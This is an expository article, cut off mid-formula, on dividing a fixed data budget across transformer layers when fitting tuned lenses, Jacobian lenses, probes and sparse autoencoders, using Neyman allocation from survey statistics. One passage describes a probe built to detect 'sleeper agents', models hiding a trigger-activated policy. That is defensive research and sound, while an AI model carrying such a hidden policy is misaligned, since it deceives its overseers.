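# Allocating a fixed data budget across layers when fitting interpretability tools

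## What is fitted at each layer, and what is the budget?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Many of its tools work on one layer at a time. A researcher collects the numbers that the network computes at that layer, fits a small statistical model to them, and uses the fitted model to work out what the layer represents. Large language models have dozens of layers, so studying a whole network usually means fitting the same tool dozens of times. Each fit uses data and computation, so researchers have to decide how much to give each layer, and most give every layer the same amount.

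### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

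A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since each layer reads from it and writes back to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

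$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The vector $h_\ell$ for one token is an activation, and activations are the raw material of every tool below.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers share much of their content, but the statistics of their activations can still differ greatly. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of interpretability tools for Google's Gemma 2 models, note that the raw size of activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer. They rescale the activations before fitting so that the same settings work throughout. Summing errors across layers requires a similar correction, or the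 layers with the largest activations will dominate the total.

### Lenses

A lens turns an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary, as if the model had to answer at that point. The oldest kind, the logit lens, comes from a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*. It takes the activation from a middle layer, skips all the later layers, and applies the model's own unembedding:

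$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens has nothing to fit, so it needs no data and serves mainly as a baseline. nostalgebraist compared its output with the model's final prediction using the rank of the final top guess in a middle layer's output and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

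The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, dropped that assumption. Their tuned lens inserts a trained "translator" at each layer, made up of a square matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

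Training starts from the identity map and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's output. Because the target is the model's own prediction, no human labels are needed. Belrose and colleagues give a single schedule for the translators of 250 optimizer steps with $2^{18}$ tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. They measure error on a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens. An early activation has not yet been through the later layers, and one linear map with an offset cannot reproduce everything those layers compute, so some divergence, called the layer's floor, would remain however much data the translator was trained on.

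The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from cause and effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask what would happen to the end of the network if someone nudged an activation at layer $\ell$ slightly. For small nudges the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes it. The matrix from a single prompt mixes the general role of a direction with its use in that one context, so they average over many:

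$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\; \frac{\partial\, h_L(t')}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)}.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $t$ is the position of the nudge, and $t'$ runs over that position and all later ones. The readout of an activation is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, where softmax converts scores into probabilities. The default lens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes its derivatives at the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

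$J_\ell$ is a sample mean, computed without an optimizer, so it is closer than the tuned lens to the quantities that survey statisticians estimate. The natural sampling unit is the prompt, because Gurnee and colleagues average over the positions within a prompt before averaging over prompts, and positions in the same text are not independent draws.

The J-lens has no training loss to report, so its error is harder to measure. Gurnee and colleagues built prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept, such as which planet is meant before naming its colour. Their score, pass@k, is the share of these concepts that appear among the top $k$ tokens of the readout. They also delete a lens direction from the residual stream and use KL divergence to measure how much the model's output changes. Agreement with the model's final prediction, the criterion used for the tuned lens,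 is a poor standard for the J-lens because it is not designed to anticipate the output.

Pass@k is poorly suited to dividing data among layers. It counts a concept as recovered if it appears at *any* layer, so it cannot show which layer had too little data. A per-layer alternative that follows from the definition is the distance between the matrix obtained from $n$ prompts and the matrix that a very large corpus would give. This distance measures only sampling error, not whether the lens is useful.

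### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. The common linear form requires estimating one direction $w$ and one offset $b$ at each layer. The probe outputs the probability $\sigma(w\cdot h_\ell + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe puts more probability on the wrong label.

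An even simpler version needs no optimizer. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger sets off a hidden policy. Its builders took a small set of prompts in contrasting pairs, in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and the answer is yes in one and no in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one group's mean from the other's:

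$$u_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[h_\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{false}}[h_\ell].$$

The score of a new activation is its projection onto $u_\ell$. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since this method uses one activation per prompt, a hundred labelled prompts yield a hundred data points at each layer, regardless of prompt length.

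A probe's accuracy on held-out examples depends on both how plainly the layer encodes the property and how well the researcher has estimated the probe. More labels improve only the estimate. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a layer lacks the property. They also ask for control tasks, which check whether the probe is exploiting something spurious, and for reports of how stable a result is across random seeds and data splits. The stability check matters most here because it bears directly on whether a layer had enough data.

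### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, a few of which at a time add up to a good approximation of an activation. Researchers usually learn one with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a shallow network trained to reproduce its input through a bottleneck. In the formulation of Lieberum and colleagues, an encoder and a decoder act on an activation $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

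Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary, and its width is the number of columns, typically much larger than the number of coordinates in $x$. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each direction in use. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Like the tuned lens, an SAE needs no labels, because its target is the activation itself.

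Dictionaries are by far the largest of these objects. On activations with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, a tuned-lens translator has about 16.8 million, and a dictionary of width 32,768 has roughly 268 million.

The standard error measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. Explained variance (EV) is one minus this fraction, and Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) compute it on held-out activations in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. EV comparisons are fair only at equal sparsity, since a dictionary that can use more directions at once will reconstruct better. Lieberum and colleagues prefer delta loss, which measures how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Delta loss has the advantage of using the same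 unit at every layer, whereas EV is relative to each layer's variance.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes good reconstruction from reproducible feature recovery, and the user may care more about the second. If the aim is to discover what concepts a model has, a direction that appears in one training run but not the next is weak evidence of a concept, even if the dictionaries from both runs reconstruct equally well.

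### Five resources under one name

"Data budget" can refer to several resources, and a project rarely runs short of all of them together.

The most literal kind of budget is text, counted in prompts or tokens, and published fits use very different amounts of it. Gurnee and colleagues average across 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 128,000 tokens in total, while each *Gemma Scope* dictionary was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

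Human labels are a separate resource, and of these tools, only probes use them. Labeling takes a person's time, and each label applies to a prompt rather than a layer.

The budget also includes computation in the model under study. A forward pass, an ordinary run of the model on some text, produces activations at every layer at once. The J-lens also needs backward passes, which carry derivatives from the end of the network towards the beginning. For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues run one backward pass per coordinate of the target vector, and each pass supplies one row of the matrix $J_\ell$ for every layer. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, that makes about 4.1 million backward passes, though they process them in batches. The number of backward passes per prompt can also be reduced without changing the number of prompts. *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made lens files from an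 open replication, covers the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 prompts but uses 32 random projections per prompt instead of all 4,096 coordinates. This cuts backward computation by a factor of 128 for the same amount of text, but the random projections add some noise.

Storage matters most for dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that 8 billion activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, and they stored around 20 pebibytes (about 20,000 tebibytes) in all. They still found that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was cheaper than generating them again, typically by a factor of ten or more.

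The last resource is optimizer steps, the updates made while training a translator, probe or dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues use batches of 4,096 activations, so training one dictionary on 4 billion tokens takes nearly a million updates. Steps and storage are easy to confuse because many projects use each activation only once in training. Koriagin and colleagues distinguish unique activations, the distinct ones in storage, from presentations, which count every time an activation is used in training, including repeats. Using each of 40 million stored activations 16 times gives 640 million presentations. This repetition can improve the fit to the stored activations, but it cannot add features that never occur in them.

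Some of these resources must be divided among layers, while others can be shared. Storage used for layer 3's activations is unavailable for layer 20's, and an update to one layer's dictionary does not train another's. But the same labelled prompt or forward pass can provide data for every layer. Giving each layer an equal amount is therefore a real choice for storage and optimizer steps, but for text and labels it often just follows from how the activations are computed.

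### Equal or unequal amounts

Suppose we train a dictionary at every layer of a 24-layer model, using one corpus of text and enough disk space for 2.4 billion activations. An equal split stores 100 million activations per layer. An unequal split of the same total might store 50 million at each of twelve layers and 150 million at each of the other twelve. The unequal split is better if the extra 50 million activations per layer lower the error at some layers by more than having 50 million fewer raises it at the others, assuming that errors at all layers count equally. This depends on how fast error falls with more data at each layer, and on how much error remains however much data is added.

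Published work mostly splits the budget equally across layers. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter on a personal website, describes a small fit on the 24-layer model Qwen3.5-0.8B. It fits 23 matrices, all on the same 100 passages of Wikipedia text, in about 11 hours on a laptop. Gurnee and colleagues also use the same corpus for every layer. In *Gemma Scope*, the number of training tokens depends on a dictionary's width (4 billion for the narrowest, 16 billion for the widest and 8 billion for the rest), not on its layer.

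Some papers in this literature do treat layers unequally, but they do so by giving some layers data and others none. Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest dictionaries at only three layers of each of the two smaller models, so the remaining layers got no data at that width. Gao and colleagues used their whole GPT-4 budget on a single layer five sixths of the way through the network, which they expected to be rich in features without being specialised for predicting the next token. Differences in dictionary width can also lead to unequal data budgets. As a rule of thumb, Barez and colleagues list dictionaries of 2 to 4 times the activation's size for early layers and 8 to 16 times for late ones. A project that followed this rule and also increased the number of training tokens with width would give late layers more data without testing whether they need it.

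Survey statisticians have a worked-out theory for this kind of decision. They divide a sample among groups, or strata, that differ in variability and in the cost of each observation. The best-known rule, Neyman allocation, gives a larger share of the sample to strata that are larger or more variable. No published study appears to have applied this theory to the layers of a neural network, so researchers still have to derive its implications for lenses, probes and dictionaries and compare them with measured error curves.

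## How does sampling theory divide a budget among unequal groups?

Suppose a statistician wants to know the average income in a country. They could draw people at random from the whole population. They could also split the population into groups that do not overlap, such as regions, draw a random sample from each, and combine the results. Statisticians call the groups strata and the second method stratified sampling. With a budget of 1,000 interviews, the statistician has to decide how many to hold in each stratum.

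### Strata and their errors

The standard notation appears in Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a textbook on surveys. Stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the population's $N$ members, so its weight is $w_h = N_h/N$. Its members differ from one another with standard deviation $\sigma_h$. The statistician samples $n_h$ of them, takes their mean $\bar{y}_h$, and estimates the population average as $\sum_h w_h\bar{y}_h$. If the draws in different strata are independent and each sample is a small part of its stratum, the variance of this estimate (its average squared error over repeated samples) is

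$$V = \sum_h \frac{w_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}.$$

For larger samples the formula has an extra term, but that term does not depend on the $n_h$, so it does not affect how to divide the sample.

Cochran gives the example of estimating the total 1930 population of 64 large American cities, about 19.6 million, from a sample of 24. One stratum holds the 16 largest cities and the other holds the remaining 48. The variance within the first is nearly ten times that within the second. The estimate from a random sample that ignores the strata has a standard error (the square root of the estimate's variance) of 2.37 million. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, with 6 large cities and 18 smaller ones, reduces the standard error to 1.37 million. Taking 12 from each reduces it further, to 1.04 million.

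To apply the formula to a neural network, we treat each layer as a stratum. Then $w_h^2$ becomes the importance the researcher gives to squared error at that layer, and $\sigma_h$ becomes the layer's noise coefficient, the constant in an error that falls as $\sigma_h/\sqrt{n_h}$. The J-lens fits this description well. Its matrix is an average over prompts, so the expected squared distance between the matrix from $n$ prompts and the one from unlimited prompts is $\sigma_h^2/n$, where $\sigma_h^2$ is the sum of the entries' variances across prompts.

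A survey combines its strata into one estimate, whereas a researcher keeps the tools for different layers separate, but the same mathematics applies to both. Wright (2016) points out in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* that dividing a sample is a case of a more general problem, which is to choose numbers $n_h$ with a fixed total so as to minimise the sum of the terms $r_h/n_h$. The constants $r_h$ can be any positive numbers, whether or not they come from a survey.

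### The optimal division

Let one observation from stratum $h$ cost $c_h$, and let $C$ be the budget left after any fixed overheads. The task is to minimise $V$ subject to

$$\sum_h c_h n_h = C.$$

The usual method is a Lagrange multiplier, a device for finding a minimum under a constraint. It adds the constraint to the objective with an unknown factor $\lambda$:

$$\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h} + \lambda\Big(\sum_h c_h n_h - C\Big).$$

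At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $n_h$ is zero:

$$-\frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h^2} + \lambda c_h = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\cdot\frac{w_h\sigma_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}.$$

Putting this back into the budget constraint gives the value of $\lambda$, and with it the whole solution:

$$n_h = C\,\frac{w_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{c_h}}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k\sqrt{c_k}}, \qquad V_{\min} = \frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_h w_h\sigma_h\sqrt{c_h}\Big)^2.$$

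This is the cost-weighted allocation. When all costs are equal, the $\sqrt{c_h}$ factors cancel and the sample sizes are proportional to $w_h\sigma_h$, which is Neyman allocation.

In the derivative condition, $w_h^2\sigma_h^2/(c_h n_h^2)$ is the reduction in variance per unit of extra spending on stratum $h$. At the optimum it equals $\lambda$ in every stratum, because if it were higher in one stratum than in another, moving some of the budget to the first would lower the total variance.

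A shorter proof, which Cochran credits to Stuart (1954), uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any two lists of numbers, $(\sum a_h^2)(\sum b_h^2) \ge (\sum a_h b_h)^2$, and the two sides are equal only when the lists are proportional. Setting $a_h = w_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{n_h}$ and $b_h = \sqrt{c_h n_h}$ gives

$$V \cdot C \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_h w_h\sigma_h\sqrt{c_h}\Big)^2,$$

with equality only when $n_h$ is proportional to $w_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{c_h}$. No allocation can bring the product of variance and cost below the right-hand side. The same proportions therefore give the lowest variance for a fixed budget and the lowest cost for a fixed variance.

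Costs enter only through their square roots, which weakens their effect. *Optimum Allocation*, a set of lecture notes, describes a survey of sword ferns over 30 squares of forest and 87 of prairie. Fern growth varies much more in the forest, with a standard deviation of 149.1 against 16.8. Forest makes up only 26% of the squares, but under Neyman allocation it gets 75% of the sample. If a forest square costs four times as much to survey as a prairie square, forest's share of the sample drops to 60%. Its share of the money is then 86%, because spending on a stratum is proportional to $w_h\sigma_h\sqrt{c_h}$, which rises with cost.

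The formula also shows that equal sample sizes are best exactly when $w_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{c_h}$ is the same in every stratum, even if the strata are otherwise very different. In Cochran's example, the stratum with fewer cities is also more variable, and these two differences almost cancel. Neyman allocation gives 12.2 large cities and 11.8 smaller ones, so taking 12 of each was already optimal to the nearest whole city. In a network, a layer that is noisier but also uses more of the budget per observation could end up with the same sample size as its neighbours.

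### Neyman, Tschuprow and the Warsaw survey

The equal-cost rule is named after the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. He argued mainly for random sampling within strata in his 1934 paper, when statisticians disagreed about whether to sample at random or pick representative districts deliberately. Neyman (1934) splits the variance into three terms, only one of which depends on how the sample is divided. That term reaches its minimum, zero, when each stratum's sample is proportional to its size times its standard deviation.

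The practical case was a survey of the Polish working class that used districts as its units. Workers were numerous in some parts of Poland and a negligible share of the people in others, so the standard deviations differed widely and the surveyors adjusted their sample sizes accordingly. Neyman considered sampling in proportion to size the best general advice when nobody knows in advance which characteristics people will want to study, because a wrong adjustment can leave the variance higher than proportional sampling would.

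The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow published the rule in 1923, before Neyman, and Kadane's *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* cites historical work that traces it back to Gram in 1883. In *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, Fienberg and Tanur (1995) report that Greenwood and Isserlis accused Neyman in print in 1927 of ignoring Tschuprow's work on a different question. Yet when Isserlis took part in the discussion of Neyman's 1934 paper, he did not notice that it left out Tschuprow's priority on allocation. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history from Statistics Canada, says Tschuprow's paper was discovered after Neyman's. That can hardly be true of the paper itself, since Fienberg and Tanur report that Karl Pearson had already discussed Tschuprow's 1923 articles in print while defending Neyman. More likely, readers had missed this one result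 among pages of formulas. Fienberg and Tanur think Neyman had more influence because Tschuprow's papers were abstract, while Neyman gave survey-takers a method they could follow.

### What an equal split costs

The size of the gain depends on how fast the variance rises as the sample sizes move away from the optimum. Take equal costs and a fixed total sample $n$. Write $n_h^*$ for the optimal sizes and $n_h$ for the sizes actually used. Substituting $w_h\sigma_h = n_h^*\sum_k w_k\sigma_k/n$ into the variance formula gives $V/V_{\min} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h (n_h^*)^2/n_h$. Since both sets of sizes add up to $n$, this rearranges to

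$$\frac{V - V_{\min}}{V_{\min}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h \frac{(n_h^* - n_h)^2}{n_h}.$$

This is Neyman's middle term in different notation. The deviations are squared, so small ones increase the variance very little. Suppose the strata that should get half of the sample receive 20% too much, and the others receive 20% too little. The variance then rises by about 4%. It rises by 1% with deviations of 10%, and by a third with deviations of 50%. Cochran also demonstrates this flatness near the optimum, and Kadane gives it as the reason rough rounding of the sample sizes usually works well.

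An equal split over equally weighted strata is an especially simple case. With $L$ strata, each of weight $1/L$ and sample size $n/L$, the variance is the mean of the $\sigma_h^2$ divided by $n$. Under optimal division it is the square of the mean $\sigma_h$, again divided by $n$. The ratio is

$$\frac{V_{\text{equal}}}{V_{\min}} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_h^2)}{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_h)^2} = 1 + \mathrm{CV}^2,$$

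where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the $\sigma_h$ values divided by their mean. The result also follows from a formula in *Stratified Sampling* (2025), a public health lecture, in which the gap between proportional and Neyman allocation is the weighted spread of the $\sigma_h$ around their average, divided by $n$. Proportional and equal allocation are the same thing when all strata have equal weight.

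As an invented example, suppose $\sigma$ rises evenly across a 24-layer network, from 1 at the first layer to 4 at the last. The mean is 2.5, the variance of the $\sigma$ values is about 0.815, and $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is $0.815/6.25$, or 0.13. The summed variance under an equal split is therefore about 1.13 times the optimal value, so optimal division cuts it by 11.5%. With 24,000 observations in total, the equal split gives each layer 1,000, while the optimal one gives between 400 and 1,600. This fourfold difference in sample sizes reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by only 6%. A researcher could get the same improvement by keeping the equal split and collecting 13% more data.

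The table gives the same calculation for other invented patterns.

| $\sigma$ over 24 equally weighted layers | Variance of equal split relative to optimum |
|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 1 to 2 | 1.04 |
| Rises evenly from 1 to 4 | 1.13 |
| Rises evenly from 1 to 10 | 1.24 |
| 12 layers at 1, 12 layers at 4 | 1.36 |
| 22 layers at 1, 2 layers at 10 | 3.02 |

If noise rises or falls steadily across 24 layers, the ratio cannot exceed 1.36, however steep the slope. The gain is large only when a few layers are far noisier than the rest. In the last row, the optimal division gives almost half of the data to two layers. Whether an unequal split is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on whether a network has such outliers.

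If only the costs differ, taking equal numbers of samples from every layer also multiplies the variance by $1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$, where CV is now the coefficient of variation of $\sqrt{c_h}$. For example, if costs run from 1 to 4 and their square roots are evenly spaced from 1 to 2, the variance rises by 4%.

Misjudging which layers are noisier can raise the variance more than the rule lowers it. Suppose the researcher in the 24-layer example reverses the order, giving the first layer the share meant for the last, the second layer the share meant for the second-to-last, and so on. The relative variance is then 1.69, compared with 1.13 for the equal split, which requires no knowledge of the layers. Neyman warned of this danger, and it is a good reason to keep the equal split unless there is real evidence about which layers are noisier.

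### Whole numbers and limits

The formulas treat sample sizes as continuous, but real ones are whole numbers. Wright (2017), in *Exact optimal sample allocation*, notes that Neyman allocation rarely gives whole numbers, that the rounded sizes may no longer minimize the variance, and that the formula can call for more units than a stratum contains.

The exact method that Wright describes in the 2016 report builds up the sample one unit at a time. It starts with one unit in each stratum. Raising a stratum's sample from $j-1$ to $j$ lowers the variance by

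$$\frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{j-1} - \frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{j} = \frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{j(j-1)}.$$

The next unit goes wherever this reduction is largest, and the process repeats until the sample is used up. This always finds the best allocation because reductions within a stratum shrink as $j$ grows, so picking the largest one available at each step collects the largest ones overall. Wright (2014) observes in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* that the method is closely linked to the way the United States divides House of Representatives seats among the states.

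For unequal costs, Kadane divides each reduction by $c_h$ and ranks the units by variance removed per unit of cost. The method was motivated by an audit of a government database, where the auditors could guess the relative costs of different records but might be wrong about the overall cost by a factor of two or even five. If all costs turn out to be twice as high as expected, the ranking does not change and the auditors stop earlier. Wherever they stop, no allocation that costs the same or less has a lower variance. A researcher who does not know how much computing time a project will get could use the same kind of ranking to allocate data across layers.

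*Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) proves this result and works through a small case with a budget of $55 and three strata whose units cost $4, $1 and $9. The continuous formula gives sample sizes of 4.36, 3.91 and 3.74. Rounding each to 4 would cost $56, which exceeds the budget. Kadane's ranking stops at 4, 4 and 3, which costs $47, because the next unit would cost $9. Its allocation is guaranteed to be optimal only for the $47 spent. Sizes of 4, 3 and 4 use the full $55 and give a variance 15% lower, within about 1% of the continuous optimum. Such gaps matter for a sample of a dozen units but are negligible with a thousand prompts per layer, though they could return if a researcher allocates data in a few large blocks.

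Limits on individual strata matter more for layers, since no layer can receive more distinct activations than the text has tokens. When the formula gives a stratum more than its maximum, the usual remedy is to set that stratum to its maximum, remove it from the problem, and apply the formula again to the remaining strata and budget, repeating as needed. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) mentions that Gabler and colleagues extended this approach to include lower limits. Wright's step-by-step method handles both kinds of limit by starting each stratum at its minimum and skipping it once it reaches its maximum.

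If no layer in the earlier example (24 layers with $\sigma$ from 1 to 4) can have more than 1,200 of the 24,000 observations, the unrestricted formula gives the last eight layers too many. Fixing those eight at 1,200 and dividing the remaining observations among the other layers takes three more over the limit. Fixing those three as well gives an allocation that fits, with eleven layers at 1,200 and the others between 466 and 1,196. The relative variance is 1.03, so a limit only 20% above the equal share keeps about four-fifths of the possible gain.

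### Assumptions behind the rule

Neyman allocation requires each stratum's standard deviation, $\sigma_h$, before the sample is drawn. *Stratified Sampling* recommends it only to statisticians who are confident in their estimates of $\sigma_h$, since poor estimates can give a worse result than ignoring the strata. Only the ratios between the standard deviations affect the allocation, so an error that doubles every $\sigma_h$ does no harm. Neyman suggested a preliminary enquiry to estimate them, and for layers a small pilot sample would serve this purpose.

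The total cost also has to be the sum of separate costs for each stratum. Cochran considers this reasonable when most of the money goes on measuring each unit, but says travel between units is better described by a cost that grows with $\sqrt{n_h}$. Kadane's ranking still works in that case, because each further unit in a stratum removes less variance per unit of cost than the one before. Shared costs are a more serious problem. Layers 3 and 20 use the same labelled prompts, so removing a prompt from layer 3 alone frees no budget for layer 20.

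The optimal division assumes that squared error falls as $1/n$. This holds for an average of independent draws, and so for the J-lens if its prompts are independent. The error of a tool trained by an optimizer may follow a different curve. Adding a constant to a layer's error doesn't change the optimal division, because the constant disappears when we take the derivative, but it makes the gain a smaller fraction of the total error.

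The rule minimises a weighted sum, which can fall even when results get worse at some layers. In the unrestricted 24-layer example, the optimal division cuts the variance at the noisiest layer by 37.5% but multiplies it by 2.5 at the quietest. This trade-off is sensible if only the total matters, but someone who wants to compare layers may prefer similar precision at each, which requires sample sizes proportional to $\sigma_h^2$ instead of $\sigma_h$.

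## How does the answer change with the goal and the error curve?

Neyman allocation minimises a weighted sum of errors that fall as $1/n$. Other goals and error curves lead to different allocations.

### The total and the worst layer

Suppose the aim is to make the largest error at any layer as small as possible. Moving data to the worst layer from the others lowers the maximum until all the errors are equal, so this goal leads to the same $\sigma_h^2$ proportions that suit comparisons between layers. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give this solution for estimating several averages equally well from $n$ observations in total:

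$$n_h = n\,\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad \max_h \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n_h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

In the earlier invented network of 24 layers, with $\sigma$ rising evenly from 1 to 4 and 24,000 observations, an equal split leaves the noisiest layer with a variance of 0.016. The worst-layer rule gives every layer a variance of 0.0071, so the worst variance falls by a factor of about 2.3.

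The total and the worst layer are two ends of a range of goals. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, minimise the $p$-norm of the variances,

$$\Big(\sum_h (\sigma_h^2/n_h)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the sum. Larger values of $p$ put more emphasis on the largest variances, and at $p=\infty$ only the maximum counts. The optimal sample sizes are proportional to $\sigma_h^{2p/(p+1)}$, so the exponent is 1 for the sum, $4/3$ for $p=2$ and 2 for the maximum. The rules compare as follows for the invented network.

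| Sample size proportional to | Quietest layer gets | Noisiest layer gets | Worst variance, relative to equal split | Total variance, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| $\sigma$ | 400 | 1,600 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| $\sigma^{4/3}$ | 286 | 1,817 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| $\sigma^2$ | 142 | 2,265 | 0.44 | 1.13 |

The first and last rows have the same total variance because, with $L$ layers, both totals equal $L\sum_k\sigma_k^2/n$ whatever the noise levels are. The worst-layer rule therefore only moves error from noisy layers to quiet ones. The $\sigma^{4/3}$ rule looks like a good compromise here because it cuts the worst variance by 45% while keeping the total within about 1% of the lowest possible.

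Allocation errors also do more harm under the worst-layer goal. Aznag and colleagues show that the loss from a slightly wrong allocation grows with the square of the deviation for finite $p$, but in direct proportion to the deviation for $p=\infty$. If the noisiest layer receives 10% less data than it should, the worst variance rises by 11%. The summed variance rises by about 1% when every layer is 10% off.

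Unequal costs matter less under this goal because the errors must be equal whatever an observation costs. The sample sizes therefore stay proportional to $\sigma_h^2$, and the costs affect only how many observations the budget allows in total.

### Weights and units

If some layers matter more than others, for example because a safety monitor will run there, the researcher can multiply each layer's error by a weight. From here on, $w_h$ is the weight on the error itself, so it replaces $w_h^2$ in the survey formula. A layer with twice the weight of an otherwise identical layer gets $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, times as much data if the goal is to minimize the weighted sum, and twice as much if the goal is to minimize the worst weighted error. A layer with zero weight gets no data, which suits someone who has already chosen a single layer but not someone who is still looking for the best one.

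Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) set weights in this way for groups in a training set in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model detects deforestation in four countries, and the researcher gives extra weight to a country whose regulators are better able to act on the results. The extra weight reflects the consequences of errors in that country, so it can be justified even if the model performs no worse there.

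The choice of units can have the same effect as a weight. If we double every activation at one layer, the squared reconstruction error of its dictionary quadruples and its noise coefficient doubles. Neyman allocation would then give the layer twice as much data relative to the others, although its activations contain the same information. Errors therefore need a common scale before we add them or look for the largest.

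Papers set that scale in several ways. *ReSAE* (2026), a method for training dictionaries at several depths of a transformer, divides each block's input by its root-mean-square size. *FineScope* (2025), which uses dictionaries to select training data, trains them to minimize the fraction of variance unexplained, so that errors are comparable across layers. Gao and colleagues use the same measure to report their errors.

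These scales can give very different results. Suppose a constant offset accounts for 90% of the average squared size of a layer's activations. A reconstruction error equal to 5% of the average squared size is then 50% of the variance around the mean. Measuring error relative to variance instead of squared size therefore multiplies the layer's weight by ten. Under Neyman allocation, this roughly triples the layer's data relative to a layer with no offset.

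Rescaling also does not make equal errors equally important. Delta loss and KL divergence are easier to add across layers because both measure effects on the model's predictions. But there is no natural way to convert between KL divergence and unexplained variance, so a project that divides one budget between lenses and dictionaries has to choose a conversion rate.

The answer also depends on whether the errors are squared. Minimising the sum of the unsquared errors $\sigma_h/\sqrt{n_h}$ gives sample sizes proportional to $\sigma_h^{2/3}$, which are closer to an equal split than Neyman's.

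### Error curves with other slopes

Trained tools often have learning curves that differ from $1/n$. A more flexible form is

$$E_h(n_h) = F_h + B_h\,n_h^{-\beta},$$

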